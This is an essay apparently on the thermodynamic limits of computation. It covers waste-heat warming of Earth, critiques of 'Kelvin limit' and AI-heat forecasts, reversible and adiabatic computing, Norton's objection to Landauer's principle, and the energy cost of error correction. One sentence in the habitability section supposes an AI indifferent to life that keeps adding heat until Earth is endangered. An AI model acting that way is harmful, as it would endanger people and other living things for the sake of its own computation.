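Earth's surface averages 288 K, or about 15 °C. The atmosphere traps some of the heat that the surface radiates, so the planet loses less heat than a bare ball would at the same temperature. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a simple formula for what happens when a civilisation releases additional heat. Earth absorbs an average of 238 watts of sunlight per square metre. If technology adds *Q* watts per square metre, the surface temperature becomes

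*T* = 288 K × (1 + *Q*/238)^¼.

The result depends on where the energy comes from. Fusion, fission and fossil fuels release energy that would otherwise have stayed in matter, so all of it is new heat. Most of the sunlight that reaches Earth turns into heat whether or not it powers a computer first, so solar panels warm the planet only by absorbing light that Earth would otherwise have reflected into space. Earth reflects about 30% of the light that reaches it, so a perfectly black and perfectly efficient panel adds 0.3 watts of heat for each watt it supplies.

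| Power used | Per square metre of Earth | Surface temperature, new heat | Surface temperature, perfect solar panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW (about today's use) | 0.04 W | 0.01 °C warmer | 0.004 °C warmer |
| 1,000 times as much | 39 W | 26 °C (11 °C warmer) | 18 °C (3.5 °C warmer) |
| 10¹⁷ W | 196 W | 62 °C (47 °C warmer) | 31 °C (16 °C warmer) |

These figures are probably too low, because the formula leaves out changes that the warming would cause, such as more water vapour in the air. When Balbi and Lingam tested the formula on the waste heat expected in the United States and western Europe in 2100, it gave 0.36 °C of warming, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

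Solar power on a planetary scale would warm the Earth. The table shows that black panels over the whole surface would raise the average temperature by 27 °C. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) calls solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe" because they only redirect heat that is already flowing, but for solar power this is wrong at that scale. Real panels also have less of an advantage over fusion than perfect ones would. A black panel that converts a quarter of its light adds about 1.2 watts of heat for each watt of electricity, compared with 2.5 watts for a fusion plant that converts 40% of its heat. Panels on dark ocean would do better, since water already absorbs most of the light that reaches it. Energy beamed down from collectors in space adds new heat, as fusion does.

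The amount of warming that is tolerable depends on what has to survive. Balbi and Lingam cite modelling in which a rapid rise of about 6 °C is enough to collapse global biodiversity, and a proposal that a 12 °C rise would make large areas uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. At a temperature of around 330 K (57 °C), a planet can enter a "moist greenhouse" state, in which so much water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere that the oceans are gradually lost to space.

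By the same formula, 10¹⁶ watts of new heat, or 6% of the power in the sunlight reaching Earth, would produce the 6 °C rise. A fusion-powered computer on the ground would therefore endanger living things long before it had trouble cooling its chips. An AI that wanted to keep Earth habitable would have to limit its heat to that level or move its hardware into space, while one indifferent to life could keep adding heat until it threatened the hardware.

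### The "Kelvin limit"

In 1969, the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned that waste heat from human activity could rival the energy from the Sun in less than two hundred years. Balbi and Lingam find that if energy use grew by 1% a year, waste heat would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of industrial growth.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) apply the argument to AI in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*. They define the "Kelvin limit" as the point at which waste heat raises Earth's surface to 373 K, the boiling point of water. They calculate that the world would reach this limit in 67 years at 15% growth a year, a rate they take from the recent growth of data centres.

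Two of Nachtrieb and Smith's assumptions need correcting. Their result implies a starting temperature of about 255 K, which is what Earth would have without a greenhouse effect. Starting from the actual 288 K halves the heat needed to reach boiling point, but because growth is exponential, this shortens the time only from 67 to 62 years. More importantly, they apply AI's growth rate to all the world's energy use, although by their own figures AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. If growth of 15% a year applied only to the 20 gigawatts that AI servers use today, the surface would take about 108 years to boil.

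*The Kelvin Limit* points out that people would die before the surface reached 373 K, so the time available is shorter than 67 years if the growth assumption holds. The table below starts from today's 20 terawatts and treats all of it as new heat. The slower growth rate in the table is the rate at which world energy supply grew in 2025.

| Threshold | New heat needed | At 1.7% growth a year | At 15% growth a year |
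|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C of warming | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ W | 370 years | 42 years |
| 330 K (moist greenhouse) | 8.8 × 10¹⁶ W | 490 years | 56 years |
| 373 K (boiling point) | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ W | 550 years | 62 years |

The choice of threshold changes the answer by at most a factor of one and a half, while the growth rate changes it by a factor of nine. World energy use has never grown by 15% a year for decades at a time, and Nachtrieb and Smith list reasons why AI's growth might slow, including energy prices and more efficient hardware. More efficient hardware would let a computer do more with each watt, but it wouldn't increase the number of watts the planet can shed.

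### Is the threshold less than seven years away?

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) puts a much more alarming number on the planet's limit and concludes that Earth will cross a critical threshold in less than 6.5 years. The first paper by the same pair, who called solar power safe, argued that waste heat would become the ultimate bottleneck for AI within decades but gave no number for the limit.

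The threshold is 1.5 °C of global warming, which they estimate is 0.3 °C away. They estimate that warming Earth's surface by one degree takes 4.76 × 10²³ joules, most of which goes into the upper ocean, so 0.3 °C takes 1.42 × 10²³ joules. Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the sunlight the planet absorbs and the heat it radiates, is 1.36 watts per square metre. This adds 2.19 × 10²² joules a year, so they calculate that Earth would reach the threshold in 6.5 years.

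Nearly all of this energy is sunlight that greenhouse gases keep from escaping, although Zhu and Zhu call it "un-emitted waste heat". Humanity's waste heat is 0.04 watts per square metre, about 3% of the imbalance. Balbi and Lingam compare it with the warming from human greenhouse gases, which is almost 70 times as large at 2.7 watts per square metre. If waste heat were the only source of warming and none of it escaped into space, it would take about 225 years to supply 1.42 × 10²³ joules. The heat from AI servers alone, 0.00004 watts per square metre, would take about 225,000 years.

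Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that carbon emissions are the main cause of the imbalance and that AI's direct heat is currently minor. Their 6.5-year figure is a forecast of ordinary global warming without AI, but they also describe a scenario in which heat from uncontrolled AI growth shortens the time to four or five years. To shorten it to five, AI would have to release an average of about 200 terawatts of heat over the whole period, which is ten times humanity's total energy use and 10,000 times what AI servers use now. For the next few years, AI will affect the climate mostly through carbon dioxide from its power plants.

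## How far can reversible computing lower the energy and heat bill?

A computer that never erased a bit would escape the Landauer limit, so it could perform more operations with the same power and the same radiators. It would still give off some heat, because a real device uses some energy to keep its computation moving forwards. But the heat from each operation falls as the device slows down. A reversible computer can therefore do more computation with a fixed supply of power by using more hardware and running it more slowly.

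### A gate that works in both directions

The Toffoli gate can compute AND without losing information. It has three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits, A and B, pass through unchanged, and the third, C, flips only if A and B are both 1.

| Inputs (A, B, C) | Outputs (A, B, C) |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
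| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

No two rows have the same outputs, so anyone who sees the outputs can work out the inputs. A second Toffoli gate placed after the first would flip C back and restore the original bits.

If C starts at 0, a Toffoli gate sets it to A AND B. If A and B are both 1, the gate performs NOT on C. If B is 1 and C is 0, the gate copies A onto C. Toffoli gates can therefore carry out any digital computation.

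The same idea applies to arithmetic. In *Engines of Parsimony* (2020), the Cambridge researcher Hannah Earley gives the example of adding two numbers and keeping only the sum. If the sum is 6, the numbers might have been 2 and 4 or 1 and 5. A program that keeps one of the two numbers along with the sum can always recover the other.

### Bennett's method

Reversible gates leave behind bits that the computation no longer needs, such as A and B after an AND. A long calculation would fill the memory with them, and erasing them would produce the heat that the gates had avoided. Landauer thought this made reversible computing useless. In 1973, the IBM physicist Charles Bennett showed how to clear the memory without erasing anything. The mathematician Lecerf had published a similar construction ten years earlier, but few people noticed it, according to Vitányi's *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible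 Computing* (2005).

Bennett's machine has a workspace, a history and a place for the output.

| Stage | Workspace | History | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | input | blank | blank |
| 1. Run the program, recording every step | answer | full record | blank |
| 2. Copy the answer | answer | full record | answer |
| 3. Run the program backwards | input | blank | answer |

In the third stage, the machine uses each entry in the history to undo one step, which also blanks the entry. Copying the answer onto blank memory destroys no information, so there is no minimum amount of heat it must release. Works in Progress' *Computers of the future* illustrates the method with the sum 3 + 5 = 8. The machine keeps enough information to get from 8 back to 3 and 5, but only until it has copied the 8.

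This takes about twice as many steps as running the program once. Memory is the larger problem, because the history grows with every step. A program that ran for a day at a billion steps per second would need 86 trillion entries.

Bennett later found a way to use much less memory. The machine saves occasional snapshots instead of recording every step of the whole program, and it undoes the snapshots it no longer needs. Suppose it splits a program into two halves. It runs the first half, saves a snapshot, runs the second half and then undoes the first, which takes three half-runs instead of two. It can split each half the same way, then each quarter, and so on. After ten rounds of splitting, the program consists of 1,024 segments, and the machine never holds more than 11 snapshots, plus the history of the segment it is working on. But it has to make 59,049 segment runs, counting the ones that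 undo earlier work, which is about 58 times as many as an ordinary computer would make.

Splitting into more parts at once saves time but uses more memory. Three rounds of splitting into ten parts give 1,000 segments, which take 6,859 runs and at most 28 snapshots. In Vitányi's statement of the general result, a program that takes *T* steps and *S* bits of memory has a reversible version that takes time proportional to *T* and memory proportional to *S* × *T*^ε, for any ε above zero. Both constants of proportionality grow as ε shrinks.

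A computer with finite memory must eventually erase something, such as old answers and data from outside. Compressing this data first reduces the heat that erasing it releases. Vitányi shows that the minimum number of bits a machine must erase to delete a file is roughly the length of the shortest program that would generate it. A short program can generate a million digits of π, but a million random bits can hardly be compressed at all. Finding the shortest program can take exponentially long, so the last savings in heat would come very slowly.

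### The billiard-ball computer

Toffoli and the physicist Edward Fredkin described a computer that would run without a power supply. Perfectly elastic balls roll across a frictionless table, bouncing off one another and off fixed walls. A ball on a given path represents 1, an empty path represents 0, and the positions of the walls determine the computation. The balls would never lose kinetic energy, so the initial push would keep the computer running forever. Fredkin's student Ressler designed a fully programmable version.

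Bennett calculated that even if a billiard-ball computer had perfect balls and a perfect table, the changing gravitational pull of turbulent gas in nearby stars would randomize the balls' motion within a few hundred collisions. Round balls magnify errors, because a ball that arrives slightly off course leaves at the wrong angle and hits the next ball even further off centre. If each collision only doubled the error, 200 collisions would multiply it by about 10⁶⁰. Heat from the table would ruin the computation sooner. The machine could steer the balls back on course, but discarding the errors would produce heat.

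Earley doubts that superconductors would let a computer run without losing energy as heat. They carry current without resistance, but this depends on particles staying in their lowest energy state. A quantum system has to combine states of different energies to move from one step of a computation to the next, which makes it vulnerable to disturbances again.

### Why slower devices produce less heat

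An ordinary chip represents a bit by the electric charge on a tiny capacitor. It charges the capacitor by connecting it abruptly to a power supply at voltage *V*. If the capacitance is *C*, this turns ½*CV*² joules into heat, however low the resistance of the wiring. The capacitor stores another ½*CV*², which also becomes heat when the chip discharges it.

An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage of the supply gradually, over a time *t*. The charge *CV* then flows as a steady current of *CV/t*. A current *I* passing through a resistance *R* produces *I*²*R* watts of heat, so the total is

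(*CV/t*)² × *R* × *t* = (*RC/t*) × *CV*².

Doubling the charging time, *t*, halves the heat. If *t* is a hundred times *RC* (the circuit's resistance times its capacitance), the circuit produces a fiftieth as much heat as an abrupt switch would. When the supply's voltage falls again, the charge returns to the supply and can be reused.

Slowing the computer down reduces heat only up to a point. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, adds two terms to the formula. One is a fixed loss from imperfect transistor switching, and the other is leakage, which grows with the time each operation takes. Below a certain speed, slowing down further therefore increases the energy per operation.

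Slow switching lets a circuit recover a charge only if the circuit still holds the value of the bit, because that value determines whether to open the path back to the supply. If the circuit has lost that value, it dissipates the full *CV*², which is about a million times the Landauer limit. As Thornton points out, reversible logic is therefore useful long before chips approach that limit.

Computers made of molecules would follow the same rule for a different reason. Molecules jostle at random, so a computation built from chemical reactions would step backwards almost as often as forwards. A slight excess of fuel would make forward steps a little more common. If 101 of every 200 steps go forwards and 99 go backwards, a bias of 1%, Earley's formula gives about 0.02*kT* of heat per net forward step, or one thirty-fifth of the Landauer limit. Doubling the bias would double both the speed and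 the heat per net step.

### More hardware for the same power

Suppose a computer has *N* elements, each performing *f* operations per second, and that each operation produces *cf* joules of heat, where *c* is a constant that depends on the hardware. Each element then needs *cf*² watts, and the whole machine needs

*P* = *Ncf*².

Solving for *f* and multiplying by *N* gives the total number of operations per second:

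*Nf* = √(*PN/c*).

Doubling the power increases computation by 41%, and so does doubling the hardware. Doubling both doubles it.

The table shows what increasing numbers of reversible chips could do with a total of one gigawatt, if each chip drew 1,000 watts at full speed.

| Chips | Speed of each chip | Power per chip | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | full speed | 1,000 W | 1 |
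| 4 million | one half | 250 W | 2 |
| 100 million | one tenth | 10 W | 10 |
| 1 trillion | one thousandth | 0.001 W | 1,000 |

Irreversible chips that use a fixed amount of energy per operation would do the same total work in every row, because the gigawatt would power a fixed number of operations per second.

Unlike an irreversible computer that is short of power, a reversible one always benefits from more hardware, because the addition lets the rest run a little slower and cooler. A 1% increase in either hardware or power adds only 0.5% more computation, so which to add first would depend on which was easier to obtain.

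The law holds only while most of the heat comes from moving the computation forwards. In the last row of the table, a chip that leaked even a milliwatt would use up its whole share of power before computing anything. Slow chips also suit only some work. A trillion chips running at a thousandth of full speed can simulate many things side by side, but a calculation in which every step depends on the previous one would take a thousand times longer.

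### How computation grows with size

The power that a ball-shaped computer can take in and radiate away grows with its surface area *A*, while the number of elements it can hold grows with its volume *V*. Substituting these into √(*PN/c*) shows that a reversible computer's speed grows as

√(*AV*),

while an irreversible computer, which needs a fixed amount of energy per operation, grows only as *A*.

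If the radius increases tenfold, the surface area grows 100 times and the volume 1,000 times. The irreversible machine becomes only 100 times faster, because its surface could remove enough heat for just a tenth of the added elements to run at full speed. Most of the interior would have to be idle or be used for storage. The reversible machine becomes √(100 × 1,000) ≈ 316 times faster, with each element running at about 32% of its former speed.

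Michael Frank, who worked on reversible chips at MIT in the 1990s, first found this law for adiabatic machines. Earley proved that no computer can beat it. The proof covers several kinds of machine separately. Mechanical parts moving through a crowd of other particles experience drag, and they reach the √(*AV*) law only if they are heavy and slow. Molecular computers reach it when every reaction has the same small bias. A quantum computer can reach it by checking itself very often. The chance of an error grows with the square of the time since the last check, so checking twice as often halves the error rate. But frequent checks also need energy, and the machine's mass limits how much energy it can hold.

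Earley's example of a molecular computer provides an estimate of the advantage for a planet. Its particles are 10 nanometres across, each takes one step per second in either direction, and the machine sheds 500 watts of heat per square metre of surface. An Earth-sized machine would use 2.6 × 10¹⁷ watts, about one and a half times the power of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

| | Ball 1 metre in radius | Earth-sized ball |
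|---|---|---|
| Net steps per second | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁴¹ |
| Bits the same power could erase per second at 300 K | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 8.9 × 10³⁷ |
| Time for each particle to advance one step | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 hours |

In the small ball, the reversible design has no advantage over a perfect irreversible computer. In the Earth-sized ball, it performs 2,000 times as many operations, assuming that one net step is equivalent to one erasure. But each particle would advance only about 5,300 steps a year, so the machine would be useful only for problems that could be divided among an enormous number of particles.

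These figures assume that heat reaches the surface freely and that the elements work independently, both of which favour the reversible machine. In a later doctoral thesis, *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* (2021), Earley found that communication and shared resources undermine the √(*AV*) law in molecular machines. Two wandering molecules can exchange data only when both happen to be at the right step at the same moment, which can take very long if the bias is weak. In the worst case, performance grows only as *A*, as in an irreversible machine, though careful design can preserve part of the advantage. Faults inside the hardware, such as damage from radioactive decay, also bring back the area law in a large enough machine, because their number grows with volume and repairing them produces heat.

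The area of the smallest smooth envelope around the machine limits how fast it can shed heat. Folds and fins inside the envelope don't help if the heat still has to cross it, but spreading the machine over more space does.

Gravity changes the scaling law only at sizes far beyond any planet. A ball as dense as water would collapse into a black hole at a radius of about 4 × 10¹¹ metres, which is 2.7 times the distance from Earth to the Sun and 60,000 times Earth's radius. It would have more than 100 million times the Sun's mass. A larger machine would have to be less dense, and the best design would be a hollow shell whose mass grew only in proportion to its radius. Its speed would then grow as the radius to the power of 1.5, and at still larger sizes only in proportion to the radius. Gravity would also slow the shell's clocks, as seen from far away, by up to a factor of three.

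### Norton's objection

The case for reversible computing assumes that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat and that reversible steps have no such minimum. In *A Hot Mess* (2019), the philosopher of science John Norton disputes both claims.

Norton argues that a memory storing data is in one state before erasure and another afterwards, rather than moving randomly among its possible states. Erasure therefore only has to move it, which by itself doesn't lower its entropy. The usual derivation starts by removing the barrier between 0 and 1, so that the bit flips back and forth at random. According to Norton, this step creates the *k* ln 2 of entropy and is specific to one way of erasing a bit.

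The physicists Andrew Jordan and Sreenath Manikandan replied to Norton's essay in a letter to Inference (2019), the magazine that had published it. They argue that a machine that resets a bit to 0 by flipping a 1 and leaving a 0 alone needs a record of what the bit holds, and that this record survives the erasure. A real eraser has to apply the same procedure whatever the data. They describe such a procedure for a particle in any of *N* wells. The machine lowers the barriers, slowly pushes the particle into the leftmost well, raises the barriers again and stops pushing. This releases *kT* ln *N* of heat, which for two wells is exactly the Landauer limit. They add that experiments agree with the principle, and that erasure without heat would allow an engine to turn heat into work in violation of the second law.

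Norton answered that this describes how today's computers work but doesn't prove that every possible eraser must work that way. Jordan and Manikandan have the better argument on this point. The laws of physics are one-to-one, so if one fixed process turns both 0 and 1 into 0, the difference between them must survive somewhere else.

Norton's other argument challenges reversible computing more directly. At molecular scale everything is in random thermal motion, so a process that creates no entropy is as likely to be at its beginning as at its end. Making the end *r* times as likely as the beginning creates at least *k* ln *r* of entropy, whether or not the step is logically reversible. For odds of 20 to 1 this is about 3*k*, more than four times the entropy of erasing a bit. Norton says that every step a computation must complete reliably needs this entropy. If that is right, running a molecular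 computer slowly could not bring its heat below about 3*kT* per step at those odds, and extra matter would stop helping once the computer reached that floor.

Jordan and Manikandan respond that outside work can drive a step to completion, as the slow push does in their example. In a reply in Inference, Norton points out that the electric field doing the pushing and the circuit that produces it also fluctuate. To overcome the fluctuations, the push has to be stronger than the resistance, and the excess turns into heat.

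Norton is right that no molecular computer can run without dissipation, and Earley reaches the same conclusion. But Norton's formula applies to whatever has to finish reliably, which can be the whole calculation rather than each step. Suppose a calculation has a million reversible steps, which the machine can take in either direction with equal ease, and only the last state has an energy low enough to make it 20 times as likely as all the others together. By the formula, reaching that state creates entropy of *k* ln(21 million), or about 17*k*, for the whole calculation. Making each step reliable separately would create 3 million *k*.

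Computing by random walk is slow, because a walker needs on the order of a trillion steps to travel a distance of a million steps. A slight push in the right direction would shorten the journey but produce more heat. The same trade-off between speed and heat leads to the √(*PN/c*) law. Norton's result therefore rules out computation that produces no heat, but it doesn't set a fixed minimum for every operation.

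The dispute makes little practical difference yet for hardware like today's. A chip that uses 600,000 times the Landauer limit per bit operation could become over 100,000 times more efficient before it reached even Norton's 3*kT*.

### Reversible chips so far

In practice, engineers have recovered only a modest share of a chip's energy. In the 1990s ordinary chips improved so fast that few people saw a need for alternatives, and Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that Frank left the field for a while. He now works at Vaire Computing, a London company that Earley co-founded. Its test chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic with a resonator, a circuit that makes the supply voltage repeatedly rise and fall. In August 2025 the chip used about 30% less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

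Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives the company's "energy-recovery factor" as 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers and 1.77 for a plain array of capacitors, at 500 million cycles per second. If the factor is the energy an ordinary circuit would use divided by the energy this one used, the savings are 29% and 44%, and the first matches the figure in Science News. Simulations had predicted a factor of 2, or a 50% saving. Earley told eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy* that the team had concentrated on the resonator and kept the logic simple and unoptimized, which probably explains part of the adder's shortfall. A second chip is meant to compete on speed, power and size as well.

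A 30% saving would be useful in a data centre, but it is far smaller than the factor of 2,000 in the planetary example. It also comes from a small test circuit, and Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* describes the company's silicon as a proof of concept. Aatmesh Shrivastava, an engineer at Northeastern University who was not involved in the work, told Science News that the technology is slow and that using more chips to compensate would raise the cost.

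Simulations suggest that larger savings are possible with current manufacturing. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) compares adiabatic and ordinary versions of several small circuits, including one that multiplies two-bit numbers. The adiabatic versions used as little as about a fifth of the energy, and they did best at reduced speeds, as the theory predicts. Nobody has yet measured these savings on a finished chip of that design.

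Larger circuits have further drawbacks. Most adiabatic designs carry each signal on two wires, one for the bit and one for its opposite, which Thornton says roughly doubles the number of devices. Engineers still design most of these circuits by hand, although RENESIS, software that Thornton describes, converts an ordinary circuit into a reversible one automatically. Thornton expects such circuits to be better suited to repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy, such as the arithmetic in AI accelerators, than to general-purpose processing.

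The main obstacle may be the power supply. According to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026), about a dozen research programmes have built adiabatic test chips, but none led to a commercial product. Almost as much power flows into a reversible chip as into an ordinary one, and the saving comes from recovering and reusing that energy. Most designs store it briefly in an inductor, usually a coil of wire. If the inductor loses a tenth of the energy in each cycle, the chip can save at most 90%, however slowly its transistors switch.

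DeBenedictis proposes superconducting inductors, which store more energy in less space and lose less of it. One layer would be enough for a small chip that controls a quantum computer and gives off at most 0.165 watts. An AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds of layers, all kept cold.

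## What does correcting errors cost in a very large computer?

By the √(*PN/c*) law, a reversible computer with a fixed supply of power can always compute faster overall by adding hardware and running each part more slowly. But hardware can develop errors even when idle, so a larger machine has more errors to find and repair. Beyond a certain size, this would take so much power that adding hardware would make the whole machine slower.

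### Where errors come from

A device that stores a bit needs an energy barrier to keep it from drifting between its two states. Heat makes its particles jostle, and occasionally they gain enough energy to cross the barrier. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) gives the probability as proportional to exp(−*E/kT*), where *E* is the height of the barrier. Each additional *kT* of height therefore cuts thermal errors by a factor of about 2.7.

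The table assumes that a bit has a trillion chances to cross each second, which is roughly how often atoms vibrate. A memory of 10⁴⁴ bits would have about one bit for every million atoms in Earth.

| Barrier height | Average time between errors in one bit | Errors per second in 10⁴⁴ bits |
|---|---|---|
| 40 *kT* | 2.7 days | 4 × 10³⁸ |
| 50 *kT* | 160 years | 2 × 10³⁴ |
| 60 *kT* | 3.6 million years | 9 × 10²⁹ |

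These errors are far more common at higher temperatures. A barrier of 60 *kT* at 300 K is only 45 *kT* at 400 K, so the bit would flip about once a year instead of once in 3.6 million years. High barriers also increase energy use in ordinary chips. A device that turned the energy of a 60 *kT* barrier into heat every time it switched would use 87 times the Landauer limit.

Particles can also pass through a barrier that they lack the energy to cross, which is called quantum tunnelling. Sandberg and colleagues give the probability as roughly exp(−2*r*√(2*mE*)/ħ), where *m* is the particle's mass, *E* is the height of the barrier, *r* is the size of the bit and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. An electron behind a barrier of 60 *kT* at 300 K gets through about three times in a million attempts if the bit is 1 nanometre across, and about twice in 10²⁸ attempts if it is 5 nanometres across.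 Cooling the device does not reduce tunnelling, because the formula does not include temperature. Heavier particles tunnel less, and a carbon atom would almost never tunnel even a tenth of a nanometre.

Radiation flips bits and damages hardware. Earley points out that cosmic rays and other outside disturbances enter through the machine's surface, so they increase no faster than its ability to shed heat. However, errors from radioactive decay inside the hardware grow with its volume. Hardware also wears out. For example, currents gradually move atoms along wires, and a broken wire keeps causing errors until it is replaced.

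### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The simplest protection is to keep three copies of a bit and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the vote is wrong when two or three copies are:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

If a single copy is wrong once in 100 times, the majority vote of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 times. But the gate that counts the votes can fail too. If it also fails 1% of the time, the result is wrong 1.03% of the time, which is slightly worse than a single copy.

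Von Neumann worked on this problem in his 1952 lectures, published as *Probabilistic Logics*. He suspected a solution existed because animal brains compute reliably with noisy components, according to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025). Voting after every step stops errors from accumulating as long as each voting gate fails less than one time in six. Above that rate, the output becomes increasingly random however often the machine votes. Even below that rate, an output can't be more reliable than the gate that produces it.

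Von Neumann's solution was to carry every signal, including the final answer, on a bundle of thousands of wires. If at least 93% of the wires are on, the bundle represents 1, and if at most 7% are on, it represents 0. After each operation, the machine shuffles the wires and combines them to push the bundle back towards all on or all off. He calculated that if each gate fails less than 1.07% of the time, a large enough bundle can make the whole machine as reliable as its builder wants.

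Von Neumann considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each of which acts every 5 microseconds and fails 0.5% of the times it acts. For the computer to run for eight hours between errors, each signal would need a bundle of 14,000 wires, and about 42,000 components would have to replace each original one. But reliability improves very quickly as the bundles grow, and 25% more wires would make errors 1,600 times rarer.

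Later researchers found higher thresholds, as *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2018) describes. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) proves that the exact threshold for two-input gates is about 8.9%, at least in circuits that use each gate's output only once. The redundancy needed is huge when components' error rates are close to any of these thresholds, but shrinks to very little when they are far below. Server memory, for example, commonly stores 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data, so it can correct any single flipped bit in the group with 12.5% more hardware.

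### Why correction produces heat

Suppose three copies of a bit should read 000, but one may have flipped. The memory could then hold 000, 100, 010 or 001, and correction has to turn all four into 000. As with any erasure, the information about which copy, if any, flipped must go somewhere else. A reversible computer can move it into blank memory, but blank memory eventually runs out. According to Sandberg and colleagues, the machine can put off spending energy on erasure, but it must erase the record before reusing that memory.

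If a computer has *r* errors per second, Lloyd gives the minimum power for removing them as

*rkT* ln 2 watts.

*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) compares error correction to a refrigerator, because error correction removes entropy from the data and releases it elsewhere.

Lloyd's minimum counts one bit of entropy per error, but rare errors carry more. If one bit in a million has flipped, the machine has to find out which one, and specifying one position out of a million takes about 20 bits. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) gives the exact entropy for a bit that flips with probability ε as

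−ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) bits.

For a probability of one in a million, this comes to 21 bits per error.

The power needed to correct errors in the memory of 10⁴⁴ bits depends strongly on the barrier. At 300 K and 40 *kT*, Lloyd's formula gives a minimum of 1.2 × 10¹⁸ watts, seven times the power of the sunlight reaching Earth. The minimum falls to 5.5 × 10¹³ watts at 50 *kT* and 2.5 gigawatts at 60 *kT*. Checking every bit once a second and recording the positions of the errors would multiply these figures by about 20 to 50. Even then, the memory with the 60 *kT* barrier would need less than a millionth of the power of that sunlight, so thermal noise is a serious problem for a planetary computer only if its barriers are too low.

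The heat from correcting errors can cause more errors. *Thermodynamic limitations on fault-tolerant quantum computing* (2024) describes how a quantum computer with too little cooling heats up until errors accumulate faster than the machine can correct them. Something similar could happen in ordinary memory, because its thermal errors also rise steeply with temperature.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

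Correcting errors is a severe problem for Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, which operates at the limits of physics. It occupies one litre, and all its mass has become energy for computing. It performs 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 10³¹ bits, at a temperature of nearly 600 million kelvin. It can remove errors only by radiating them from its surface, at up to about 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits per second, so it can tolerate only about one error in 10¹⁰ operations.

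Even at that error rate, a computer the size of a milk carton would have to take in and radiate 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. At that power, it would replace all its energy in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd concludes that such a computer would have to run more slowly than the laws of physics otherwise allow.

A larger computer can also tolerate fewer errors per operation. Errors cannot leave the computer faster than light, and each bit in Lloyd's machine flips about 10¹⁰ times in the time light takes to cross the machine. A machine ten times as wide at the same temperature could tolerate only a tenth as many errors per operation.

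Lloyd also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores a bit on each atomic nucleus and performs 10⁴⁰ operations per second. If it filled a one-litre cube at 300 K, its surface would radiate 28 watts, enough to remove the heat from correcting only one error in every 10¹⁸ operations. For a ball of the same material with Earth's mass and surface area, the limit would be one error in about 10²⁷ operations.

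### Can a reversible computer afford to correct its errors?

In *Reversible Fault-Tolerant Logic* (2005), Boykin and Roychowdhury designed an error-correcting circuit made entirely of reversible gates. The circuit stores each bit as three copies, spreads the copies over nine bits, takes three majority votes and keeps the three results. The other six bits hold a record of the errors, and the machine has to replace them with blank ones.

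If blank bits are always correct, the scheme works as long as each gate fails less than once in 108 operations. If gates can act only on neighbouring bits, that limit drops to one in 273 on a flat grid and one in 2,109 along a single line.

One round of protection replaces each gate with 21 gates and each bit with 9 bits. A second round protects those gates in the same way, which brings the totals to 441 gates for each original gate and 81 bits for each original bit. If gates fail at a tenth of the threshold rate, two rounds let a module perform a million operations reliably, compared with about a thousand without protection.

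Every added gate can fail, and correcting its failures releases entropy. A reversible gate can imitate an ordinary irreversible one by discarding 1.5 bits, so an error-corrected reversible gate that releases more than this has no advantage over an irreversible gate. Boykin and Roychowdhury find that the advantage disappears when the error rate is close to the threshold for error correction.

A planetary computer must meet a much stricter requirement because it performs so many operations. Earley's Earth-sized molecular computer would take 1.8 × 10⁴¹ steps per second. The table applies Boykin and Roychowdhury's formulas to a machine that runs at that speed and should make less than one uncorrected error a year.

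| Failure rate of each gate | Rounds of protection | Gates per original gate | Bits per original bit | Entropy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,080 | 6 | 86 million | 531,441 | 1,700 to 1 million bits |
| 1 in a million | 4 | 194,481 | 6,561 | 0.006 to 4 bits |
| 1 in a billion | 3 | 9,261 | 729 | 0.0000003 to 0.0003 bits |

With the least reliable gates, the reversible machine would release at least a thousand times as much entropy as an irreversible gate must. With gates that fail once in a million operations, it might lose its advantage. With the most reliable gates, it would release at least 5,000 times less entropy than the 1.5 bits, but it would still need 729 times as many bits. Better codes could reduce these overheads, since Boykin and Roychowdhury present their circuits only as proof that correction is possible. Many computations could also tolerate more than one error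 a year.

### Errors in today's computers

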